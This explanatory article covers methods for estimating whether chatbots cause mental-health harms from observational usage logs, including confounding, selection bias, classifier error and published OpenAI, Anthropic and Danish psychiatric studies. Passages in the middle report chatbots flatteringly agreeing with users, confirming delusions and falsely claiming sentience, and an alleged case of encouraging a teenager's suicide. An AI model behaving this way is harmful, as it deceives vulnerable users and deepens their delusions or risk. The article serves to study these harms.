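# Estimating the causal harms of deployed AI models from observational usage data

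## What is a causal harm, and what do usage logs record?

AI companies keep usage logs of their chatbots, which record who used a model and when, which version answered, and what the user and the model wrote. Researchers have begun to use these logs to study whether AI models harm people, for example by making users depressed, reinforcing delusions or spreading false beliefs. A model has caused someone harm only if that person would have fared better without it, or with a different one, but logs record only what did happen. Epidemiologists and economists have faced the same problem for decades with drugs, diets and policies. Their methods for drawing causal conclusions without an experiment are called observational causal inference.

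A user might start talking to a chatbot in January, return to it most evenings, and have depression by June. Public concern about AI and mental health rests largely on cases like this. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life. It also describes a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canadian national security. The log for such a person may contain thousands of messages, but it doesn't record how the same months would have gone with another chatbot or with none, which we would need to know to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm.

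### Potential outcomes and average effects

Statisticians call the two possibilities potential outcomes. Let Y equal 1 if the user has depression in June and 0 if not. Y(1) is what Y would be if the user talked to the chatbot, and Y(0) is what Y would be if the same user did not. The chatbot caused the depression if Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. If both equal 1, the user would have had depression in June either way.

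*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) illustrates a causal effect on an individual with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. The textbook stipulates that he would have lived without the transplant. In practice, nobody observes both outcomes for one person, so the effect on an individual generally can't be determined.

The average causal effect is easier to estimate. It is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a stated population. Suppose the mean score on a depression questionnaire would be 6.5 points if everyone in a town used the chatbot and 6.0 points if nobody did. The average causal effect is then 0.5 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean is a risk. If 60 in 1,000 people would become depressed with the chatbot and 50 in 1,000 without it, the risk difference is 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, or ten extra cases per 1,000 people, and the risk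 ratio is 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2.

The risk ratio and the risk difference can give very different impressions of the same harm. Hernán and Robins give the example of an outcome that occurs in 3 in a million people with the exposure and 1 in a million without it. The risk ratio is 3, which sounds alarming, while the risk difference is 0.000002, which is negligible for any one user. But Mills Rodrigo puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at over 900 million people, and across 900 million people the same difference would mean 1,800 extra cases. An estimate of harm from a product of this size needs both measures.

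An average can also hide harm. In the textbook's imaginary family of 20, the transplant kills six people who would otherwise have lived and saves six who would otherwise have died, so the average effect is zero. A chatbot that causes depression in some lonely users and ends it in others could also have an average effect of zero, which is a good reason to estimate effects within groups of users as well as overall.

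Writing Y(1) for a single person also assumes that other people's use of the chatbot does not change that person's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. The assumption is reasonable for a private conversation about insomnia, but much less so for a false rumour that the user passes on.

### Three conditions for a causal reading

Real data give Y(1) only for people who used the chatbot and Y(0) only for people who did not. The difference in average outcomes between these groups equals the average causal effect only under certain conditions, and Hernán and Robins set out three.

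**Exchangeability** means that exposed and unexposed people are comparable, given what the analyst has measured. For example, among people of the same age and psychiatric history, those who used the chatbot would have had the same risk of depression without it as those who never used it. In symbols, Y(a) is independent of A given L, where A is the exposure, a is any value it can take, and L is the set of measured characteristics. Analysts can't confirm this from the data, because it concerns what would have happened to exposed people if they hadn't been exposed. They have to argue for it from knowledge of why people use chatbots.

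**Positivity** means that every kind of user has some chance of each exposure. If a provider gives its newest model to all paying subscribers and an older one to everybody else, its logs contain no free users with the newest model, so they provide no direct evidence of how free users would have fared with it. Unlike failures of exchangeability, failures of positivity can show up in the logs, for example as groups in which everyone had the same exposure.

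**Consistency** means that the exposure is well defined and matches what people in the data did. Hernán and Robins point out that "the effect of aspirin" has no meaning until someone specifies the contrast, such as 150 mg a day for five years against no aspirin. In *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, attendance covers different traditions, congregation sizes and styles of ritual, which makes even an unbiased estimate hard to interpret. "AI use" is at least as mixed, since it includes both asking for a recipe once a week and confiding in a companion character every night.

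Hernán and Robins concede that the three conditions are "often heroic". A larger dataset does not relax them. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that whether to believe an estimate built on millions of records depends on what the analyst assumes about how those records relate to the question. The paper's contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

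### "The effect of AI" is several questions

To meet the consistency condition, researchers must choose what to compare. At least four comparisons matter in debates about AI harms, and different people need different ones.

| Question | Exposure | Comparison | Who could act on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use against no use | Six months with a chatbot | Six months without any | Parents, doctors, legislators |
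| One version against another | The new model | Its predecessor, or a rival | A provider deciding on a release or withdrawal |
| One style of reply against another | Flattering replies | Neutral replies to the same messages | Engineers who train the model |
| Heavy use against light | Two hours a day | Ten minutes a day | Designers of usage limits and break reminders |

The answers can differ. Suppose that 5% of a population would become depressed with no chatbot, 4% with last year's model and 4.5% with this year's. This year's model is then harmful compared with last year's but beneficial compared with no chatbot. The same figures could support a headline that AI causes depression or one that AI prevents it, depending on the comparison group.

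A chatbot's style of reply is the hardest of these exposures to define, because the user helps to produce it. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned the uncivil one. The therapist steers the exchange back to civility, while the troll opens with an insult and the exchange grows more hostile. Randomisation identifies the effect of being assigned the uncivil chatbot but does not by itself identify the effect of an uncivil conversation, because the incivility each person met depended partly on who they were. Fresh and Shin therefore treat the assigned condition, the policy that governs the chatbot's replies, a single message and the whole conversation as separate causal objects, each with its own assumptions.

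In ordinary logs, nobody has assigned the treatments. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, note two further obstacles: systems tailor content to the individual user, and content varies in many dimensions at once. For example, warm replies differ from cool ones in much besides warmth, and they go to different users.

### What the logs hold

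Logs record the exposure best. OpenAI's privacy policy lists the date and time of each request, the features a person uses, feedback on replies, time zone, country and device type. Providers also have the text of stored conversations, the model version behind each reply, and the account's age and settings, such as whether memory of earlier chats is turned on.

Outsiders can get a rough idea of such records from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts from people who were offered free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations collected. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), WildChat's logs include the time of every reply to the second and a hashed (scrambled) internet address for the user. Few surveys could record what people did, and when, nearly as precisely.

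Usage logs identify users less reliably than they record times. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through account logins and cookies. In WildChat they had only hashed IP addresses, and they discarded 3,099 of these, with 677,000 conversations, as probable shared networks. Even the Copilot records did not mark a user's first conversation, so they excluded everyone who appeared in the first three months of data and treated later arrivals as new. The missing start date matters for causal work because without it an analyst cannot tell what a user was like before exposure.

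### What the logs lack

The larger gaps in usage logs concern outcomes and the reasons for use. A chatbot provider does not usually have its users' diagnoses or prescriptions, and it learns of a divorce or a lost job only if the user mentions it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports that the platform did not collect users' gender or prior familiarity with AI. The study found a small set of heavy users whose conversations grew more emotional over time, but could not determine whether the model's behaviour or events in those users' lives caused the change. A pop-up survey, which received 4,076 responses about how people saw ChatGPT, helps with the missing outcomes, but only for people who chose to answer.

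One provider's logs also omit the use of rival products, so a person who appears to be a light user of one chatbot may use another heavily. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised models, asked participants how often they used AI, and its main results held when the analysis included their answers. An analyst who has only one provider's logs cannot run this check.

Usage logs also don't record what happens after someone stops using a model. An account may go inactive because the person recovered, switched to a competitor or went into hospital. Some records are also deleted. Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from its back-end storage within 30 days, although it may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them. Even when researchers can analyze the text of conversations, they may not be able to follow a person over time. *Who's in Charge?*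 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude individually, without following users from chat to chat, so it could seldom establish whether anyone had acted on the advice.

These gaps allow three distortions. Confounding occurs when something influences both the exposure and the outcome, as when a divorce leads a person to chat late into the night and to become depressed. Reverse causation occurs when the outcome, or its early signs, leads to the exposure, as when low mood and sleeplessness lead a person to chat late into the night. Selection bias arises from who enters the analysis, who stays in it and whom the analyst keeps.

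The evidence that reaches the public can be heavily selected. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals linked to chatbots. Its founder told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of these conversations began with a search for therapy, but cautioned that people had submitted the cases themselves. The collection is valuable for showing how such spirals unfold, but it cannot be used to estimate their risk because it does not count the users who never had one.

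Selection can also look like change over time. Copilot users as a group sent increasingly complex messages, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals changed far less than the group did, and that most of the trend came from newcomers with different habits. An analyst who compared one month's users with another's would mistake the arrival of different people for an effect of the product.

### Why randomised trials leave gaps

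A randomised trial prevents confounding by assigning exposures at random, so the groups are alike on average even in things that nobody measured. But Hernán and Robins describe trials as "often unethical, impractical, or untimely", and all three problems apply to chatbots.

The most obvious problem is that a trial can miss rare outcomes. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial of ChatGPT, and 981 completed it. If none of those 981 had suffered a particular serious outcome, the result would have ruled out only risks above about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Among 900 million users, a risk of that size would affect about 2.7 million people.

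Harm can also be delayed. The trial's 28 days would have covered only the first few weeks of the user's chats, which began in January, and missed the months up to June. All nine groups in that trial used ChatGPT, with different voices and tasks, so no group went without a chatbot. A longer trial could include a group without one, but its members might use AI against the rules, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among the main threats to a valid result.

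Researchers also cannot ethically assign vulnerable people to a model they expect to reinforce delusions. Phang and colleagues say that users should know about and opt into any experiment on their emotional well-being. They are surely right, but the people who opt in may not be those most at risk.

Finally, both models and the ways people use them change over time. The guidelines advise researchers to fix the model version for the length of a study and to treat the finding as evidence about that configuration. WildChat's public records span 28 months and include six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, so a two-year trial could easily end with a finding about a model that few people still used. Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week experiment on a coding agent that covers routine debugging, after which people begin using the agent to move whole codebases to new systems. Reweighting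 the experiment's results cannot recover the effect on this new task, because the experiment never included it.

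## Do counts of troubling conversations measure harm?

Most of the numbers in the public debate about AI and mental health are counts of users who show signs of psychosis, conversations that might mislead someone, or patients whose medical notes mention a chatbot. These counts show how often something appears among people who use AI, but not how often it would have appeared among the same people if they hadn't used it, so nobody can calculate AI's effect from the counts alone.

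### What researchers counted

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025 with an update to GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that, among users active in a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap.

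WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) applied these shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. This gave about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with possible suicidal thoughts. OpenAI had not disclosed exactly how it identifies such users, but WIRED reports that the company can consider a person's whole chat history. For example, a user who has never discussed science and suddenly claims a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize may be delusional.

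Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic counted conversations instead of users. They drew their 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week, 12 to 19 December 2025, and rated them for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. They used Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues presented in *Clio* (2024), which uses AI models to identify aggregate patterns in conversations so that no employee needs to read the raw text.

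A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe" and described what had happened in them. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone. The larger model rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion.

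Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as ending a relationship because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations. This rate is closer to a measure of harm, but some of these users might have held and acted on the same beliefs without Claude.

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for mentions of chatbots. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they searched more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings supplied by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and agreed that 38 patients' use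 of a chatbot had potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions (11 patients). They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

We can't calculate the risk of harm from the 38 cases. Staff in these hospitals don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used one, or how many were harmed and never mentioned it.

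*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at individual cases. The team obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had, and used a language model to label each of the 391,562 messages using a list of 28 codes. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. Journalists had independently corroborated the events in some of the logs, so there is little doubt that these people came to harm. But the team left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and it had no comparison group of users who stayed well. The percentages therefore describe what delusional conversations contain, but we can't use them to determine which features, if any, made those conversations delusional.

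OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is a share of users in one week, Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, and the 38 patients out of 54,000 (also 0.07%) are a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years. Because these percentages measure different things, their similarity is a coincidence.

### How many people would have fallen ill anyway

A product with a very large audience will have many users who develop psychosis for reasons unrelated to it. Epidemiologists measure the incidence of psychosis as the number of new cases per person-year, which is one person observed for one year. In *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of first episodes among people aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7.

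Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, half as many again as ChatGPT had when OpenAI made its estimates, and that it has no effect on anyone's mental health. The expected number of first episodes among its users in a year is

1,200,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 319,000.

That is about 6,100 people a week. If everyone in this audience uses the chatbot weekly, all 6,100 will have used it within days of falling ill. Many will have talked to it about their new beliefs, and relatives who later read the logs will find pages of delusional conversation. There could therefore be thousands of distressing, true stories even if the chatbot caused no harm.

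Now suppose instead that the chatbot raises the risk of a first episode by 10%. It would cause about 32,000 extra cases a year, a public health disaster, but a count of cases among users would still not reveal the harm. The confidence interval around the pooled incidence implies between 264,000 and 380,000 cases without any effect from the chatbot, so a total of 351,000 would fall within the expected range.

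The true uncertainty is even larger, because Jongsma and colleagues found that incidence varied tenfold between settings, and most of the studies they reviewed came from Europe. Rates were higher among men and ethnic minorities, and in studies that used population registers. An analyst would need to know who the users are before choosing a baseline, and even then would do better to compare them with similar people who did not use the product.

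OpenAI's 0.07% is not directly comparable to this incidence, which counts only people who fall ill for the first time. OpenAI's figure is closer to a prevalence, the share of people who have a condition in a given period, so it includes people who have been ill for years. It also includes mania, and it misses anyone who is ill but shows no sign of it in a chat. To learn whether 0.07% is high, we would need the share of comparable non-users who would show the same signs, by the same test, in an average week, but no such figure exists because non-users have no chats to test.

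The same gap affects comparisons between groups of patients. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode, who may therefore be especially vulnerable. The percentage alone can't show this, because if first-episode patients also made up 61% of the centre's chatbot users with psychosis, they would be at no greater risk than the others.

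### Why most flagged users may be false alarms

So far we have assumed that the counts are accurate. For rare conditions they may be far off, even with a good classifier (a program that sorts users or messages into categories). A classifier's quality is described by its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

A hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens a million users, 0.1% of whom are truly in crisis.

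| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not in crisis | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged users, about 8%, are in crisis. The classifier rarely misjudges any one user, but false flags outnumber true ones because there are 999 users who are not in crisis for every one who is. Reporting the flagged share as the prevalence would give 1.09%, about eleven times the true figure.

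OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, which compares its system to a medical test for a rare disease and accepts some false positives as the price of finding enough true cases. Its classifier must be much more specific than the one in the table, or it would have flagged far more than 0.07% of users. But small errors still matter at this level. If 0.07% is the raw share of flagged users, and sensitivity is 90%, the true prevalence follows from

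true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The true prevalence is 0.067% if the specificity is 99.99%, but only half that, 0.033%, if the specificity is 99.96%. Without the error rates, outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, or whether OpenAI had already corrected for such errors.

Two members of Moore and colleagues' team read every message that their model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The team had already set a strict threshold for these codes to limit false alarms, and the logs came from people who were often in crisis. Ordinary users would have far fewer true cases, so the share of false alarms among their flagged messages would probably be much higher. The check covered only flagged messages, so it does not show how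 many the model missed.

Anthropic's figures need the same caution. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their model's grades fell within one step of a human's. That standard counts a "severe" from the model and a "moderate" from the human as a match, yet the headline figure depends on this distinction. They also suggest that their estimates of distortions that took hold are probably a lower bound, because many users never return to say that they regret following the advice. That reasoning accounts for missed cases but not for false positives, which would inflate the estimates. Wrongly labelling one conversation in 5,000 as a case would add 0.02 percentage points, more than two-fifths of the reported 0.048%. The paper's confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% is narrow because the sample is huge, and it does not allow for labelling errors. Such errors would also distort any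 effect that a researcher estimated from the same labels.

### How a record review became a causal claim

The Danish team did not claim to have measured an effect. Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, states that the study "does not document a direct causal relationship". Petrova likewise writes that the patients might have got worse without a chatbot.

But the same press release opens by saying that patients who use chatbots risk getting worse, and that the study shows this. The caveat comes much further down, and some later accounts left it out or changed the finding. Futurism kept some of the caution, writing that chatbot use "appeared to worsen symptoms". Fortune (2026) reported that the study shows increased use may lead to worsening symptoms, although the researchers had no measure of how much each patient used a chatbot. The number of notes that mentioned possible harm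 did increase, but Østergaard attributes part of that to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* said the researchers had found chatbots to be reinforcing delusions and hallucinations.

The strongest version of this claim appears in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, though the monitor's entries do not represent its official views. The entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) includes an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The explanation gives this as the reason for classifying the case as an incident, meaning a harm that has happened, rather than a hazard. Besides referring to legal actions, the entry presents the Danish study as evidence that harm has occurred.

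The AI Incident Database's *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions* presents OpenAI's estimates as part of an incident in which the company's system allegedly harmed its users. The entry also cites press reports of hospitalisations and deaths, but it dates the incident to 27 October 2025, the day OpenAI published its figures. A researcher who counted database entries to see whether AI harms were rising would therefore be partly counting a company's decision to release statistics.

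Coverage of the study of 19 users exaggerated it in a different way. Harrison Dupré (2026) covered the study in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. "Huge" fits the number of messages but not the number of people, and even twenty thousand messages from one person are evidence about only that person's illness.

A warning can still be reasonable. Østergaard argues in the Aarhus University release that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, while agreeing that causation is hard to prove. A psychiatrist can sensibly ask patients about their chatbot use because of 38 worrying cases and a plausible mechanism, since asking takes little effort. But a regulator who wants to know how many illnesses a ban would prevent needs an estimate of the effect, which these cases can't provide. *The Parallel Consultation*,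 a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, similarly concludes that case reports in general can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

### What counts are good for

Counts and case reviews are a good way to discover harms nobody thought to look for, much as drug regulators use doctors' reports of suspected side effects. Public concern has centred on delusions and suicide, but according to Petrova the Danish notes also included five patients who used chatbots to fixate on calories, which worsened their eating disorders. Other patients used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. Researchers can now include these outcomes in studies with a comparison group.

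Researchers can also use logs to study how a harm might come about. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential to distort users' view of reality came mostly from models agreeing flatteringly with what users already believed, and much less often from invented facts. Most of these exchanges also escalated. This suggests engineers should test changes to how a model responds to dubious claims before working on its general accuracy.

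However, mechanisms inferred from logs remain hypotheses. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, but people who already intend to talk for a long time may also be more inclined to romance. Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of future work that they show only correlations, but they write in their conclusion that such themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

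Finally, counts can track a model's behaviour over time if the classifier stays the same. If the true share of users in crisis rose from 0.10% to 0.15%, the share flagged by the imaginary classifier in the table would rise from 1.09% to 1.13%, so a 50% increase would look like a 4% one. If instead the users stayed the same but an update lowered the classifier's specificity from 99% to 98.9%, the flagged share would rise to 1.19%, a bigger change than the real increase produced. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools will keep changing. Companies could avoid this problem by running the old and new classifiers side by side for a while.

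Counts of a model's replies are easier to interpret than counts of users in distress, because the replies are what the company wants to change. OpenAI estimates that in difficult mental health conversations, its update cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65%. This estimate measures a change in the model's behavior but, as WIRED points out, doesn't show whether any user sought help sooner.

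A trend can have several causes even when the classifier stays the same. Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading prompts to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards riskier topics could not fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings.

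Better models could have raised the rate by making fewer ordinary mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are troubling, the rate is 2%. If improved coding then removes 300 complaints about faulty code, the same 20 conversations are 2.9% of the remaining 700. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to the new models. They note that it built up over several months, whereas a release alone should have produced a sudden increase.

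## Why do the heaviest users look worse off?

Counts of troubling conversations have no comparison group, but a provider can use its logs to compare people who talk to its model for hours a day with people who open it once a week. The heavy users often turn out to be lonelier or more dependent on the model. However, people choose how much to use a chatbot, so those who use it heavily may have been worse off to begin with.

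### A gap with no effect behind it

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are lonely. Lonely people have more reason to talk to it, so 60% of them use it heavily, compared with 10% of the other 9,000. Over the next six months, a lonely user has a 20% risk of becoming depressed and any other user has a 5% risk. The chatbot has no effect on anyone, so these risks are the same however much a person uses it.

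| | Heavy users | Became depressed | Light users | Became depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 600 | 120 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Not lonely | 900 | 45 (5%) | 8,100 | 405 (5%) |
| Total | 1,500 | 165 (11%) | 8,500 | 485 (5.7%) |

Heavy users are 1.93 times as likely as light users to become depressed, even though the chatbot harmed nobody. The whole gap exists because 40% of heavy users are lonely, compared with about 5% of light users. An analyst whose logs don't record loneliness sees only the bottom row of the table.

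Confounding of this size can also hide a benefit. If heavy use cut everyone's risk by a fifth, to 16% for lonely users and 4% for the rest, 132 of the 1,500 heavy users would become depressed, or 8.8%, which is still about one and a half times the rate among light users. An analyst who knew which users were lonely could compare heavy and light users within each row, or reweight the two groups to have the same share of lonely users.

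In the example, loneliness comes first and never changes. Real users may become lonelier while they are using a chatbot, and the loneliness may then increase their use, which is reverse causation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) notes that the influence can run both ways at once. Knowing which change was recorded first helps only partly. Someone who is becoming depressed may start avoiding friends in March, use a chatbot more in April and not score badly on a depression questionnaire until May, so the illness would appear to have begun after the extra use.

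### How OpenAI chose its heavy users

The best-known evidence about heavy users comes from two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025. In the first, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking comfort or the model using a pet name. They compared "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, with a random sample of the feature's users. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often.

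The rule for choosing power users affects what this comparison means. Each day, the team ranked people by how many voice messages they had sent, and anyone in the top 1,000 joined the power group for the rest of the study. The group therefore mixes people who talked to ChatGPT for hours every day with people who had one day of unusually heavy use. A breakup could cause both a day like that and a run of emotional conversations, regardless of how ChatGPT responded.

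The rule also means the team began following these users only once they were already using ChatGPT heavily, which Phang and colleagues acknowledge may bias the results. For each power user with at least 14 days of use, the team fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, and a small minority rose. If many people joined the group at an emotional peak, their conversations would tend to become calmer afterwards anyway, so the falling lines are weak evidence that ChatGPT is harmless.

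The pop-up survey added a second layer of selection. It ran on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices, so it missed voice users who never visited the site or who ignored the survey. It received 2,333 responses from control users and 1,743 from power users. The team then kept only power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, which left about 6,000. Only around 400 people both met that threshold and completed the survey.

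Those 400 are the basis for the finding that people who consider ChatGPT a friend have more emotional conversations with it. The two groups gave broadly similar survey answers, even though their conversations differed a good deal. Heavy users may not see themselves as attached to ChatGPT, or the most attached of them may have ignored the pop-up, and the responses are consistent with both explanations.

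The two studies together suggest how strong self-selection can be. In a separate sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. These logs alone can't show whether voice made people more emotional. In the second study, a trial in which researchers decided who would use voice, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users' conversations contained more emotional cues. They conclude that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice. The comparison is imperfect because the trial's participants were paid and many had set topics to discuss, but it suggests that most of the large difference in the logs came from who chose voice.

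### What the four-week trial randomised

The trial's nine conditions combined three modes with three tasks. The modes were text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice. The tasks were to discuss a personal topic each day, an impersonal topic each day, or anything the participant liked. Everyone was to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could use it for longer. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning signs of addiction. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the results omit any effect on those two measures during that week.

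Participants were randomly assigned a mode and a task, but they chose how long to talk. Most stayed close to the required total of 140 minutes, while a few went far beyond it. The heaviest users socialised less by the end than at the start, and their dependence and problematic use had risen. Although this result came from a randomised trial, it is an observational comparison like the one in the table. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, describes the links between longer use and worse outcomes as correlations.

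Differences in how much people socialised at the start can't account for the decline in socialising among heavy ChatGPT users. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT only slightly more. The correlation between initial socialising and total time spent was −0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Time spent correlated more strongly with the change in socialising, at −0.217. People who began with few contacts also tended to gain some over the month, which would have made heavy users look slightly better. Events during the month could explain the decline. For instance, a participant whose flatmate moved out might have had fewer people to talk to and more free evenings.

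Measurement can also make heavy users look more emotional than they are. In the trial, a conversation counted as emotional if a classifier flagged any message in it, so longer conversations had more chances of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, it would flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. When Phang and colleagues corrected for length, heavy users still had more emotional conversations, but the heaviest stood out less.

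#### Adjusting for time spent

The trial's main results changed between versions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) compared the conditions while adjusting for how long each person used ChatGPT. In that analysis, people with either voice were less lonely, less dependent on the chatbot and less prone to problematic use than people with text. The October revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. It reports instead that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

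Adjusting for time spent can create a difference between randomised groups where none exists. Average use in the trial ranged from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day depending on the condition, so the time people spent was partly a result of their assigned condition.

Suppose the 10,000 users in the first table are the text group of a large trial, and another 10,000 users, with the same share of lonely people, get a chatbot with an engaging voice. The voice has no effect on depression, but everyone finds it more appealing than text, so 90% of lonely people and 40% of the others in this group use the chatbot heavily.

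| Became depressed | Text | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 165 of 1,500 (11.0%) | 360 of 4,500 (8.0%) |
| Light users | 485 of 8,500 (5.7%) | 290 of 5,500 (5.3%) |
| Everyone | 650 of 10,000 (6.5%) | 650 of 10,000 (6.5%) |

The bottom row correctly shows that the voice makes no difference. But an analyst who adjusts for use compares heavy users with heavy users and light users with light users, and in both comparisons the voice appears to protect people. This happens because text is less appealing, so the people who use it heavily are disproportionately lonely (40%). The voice attracts many people who aren't lonely, so only 20% of its heavy users are. Randomisation made the full voice and text groups alike, but splitting them by later use means comparing people who differ in loneliness.

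Adjustment can also remove a real effect. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking for longer, then comparing people who talked for equally long leaves out that harm. Both errors can occur at once, and they need not cancel out. Adjusting for characteristics measured before assignment, such as age or initial loneliness, doesn't cause this problem, because the assigned condition can't have changed them.

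Dropping participants for what they did after assignment carries a similar risk. To be counted among the 981 who completed the trial, participants had to fill in the main surveys, never miss the daily survey for more than three days in a row, and hold at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. The nine groups ended up similar in size, averaging 109 people, with a minimum of 99. But different kinds of people might have stayed in each group, for instance if a warm voice kept lonely people in the trial who would have quit if assigned to text.

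The October result is more trustworthy than the earlier one about the effects of the modes and tasks, but it does not show that they had no effect. Each mode had roughly 327 participants. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed smaller effects. The result also does not settle whether using ChatGPT for longer is harmful. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning people different time limits.

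### Who is left after a year

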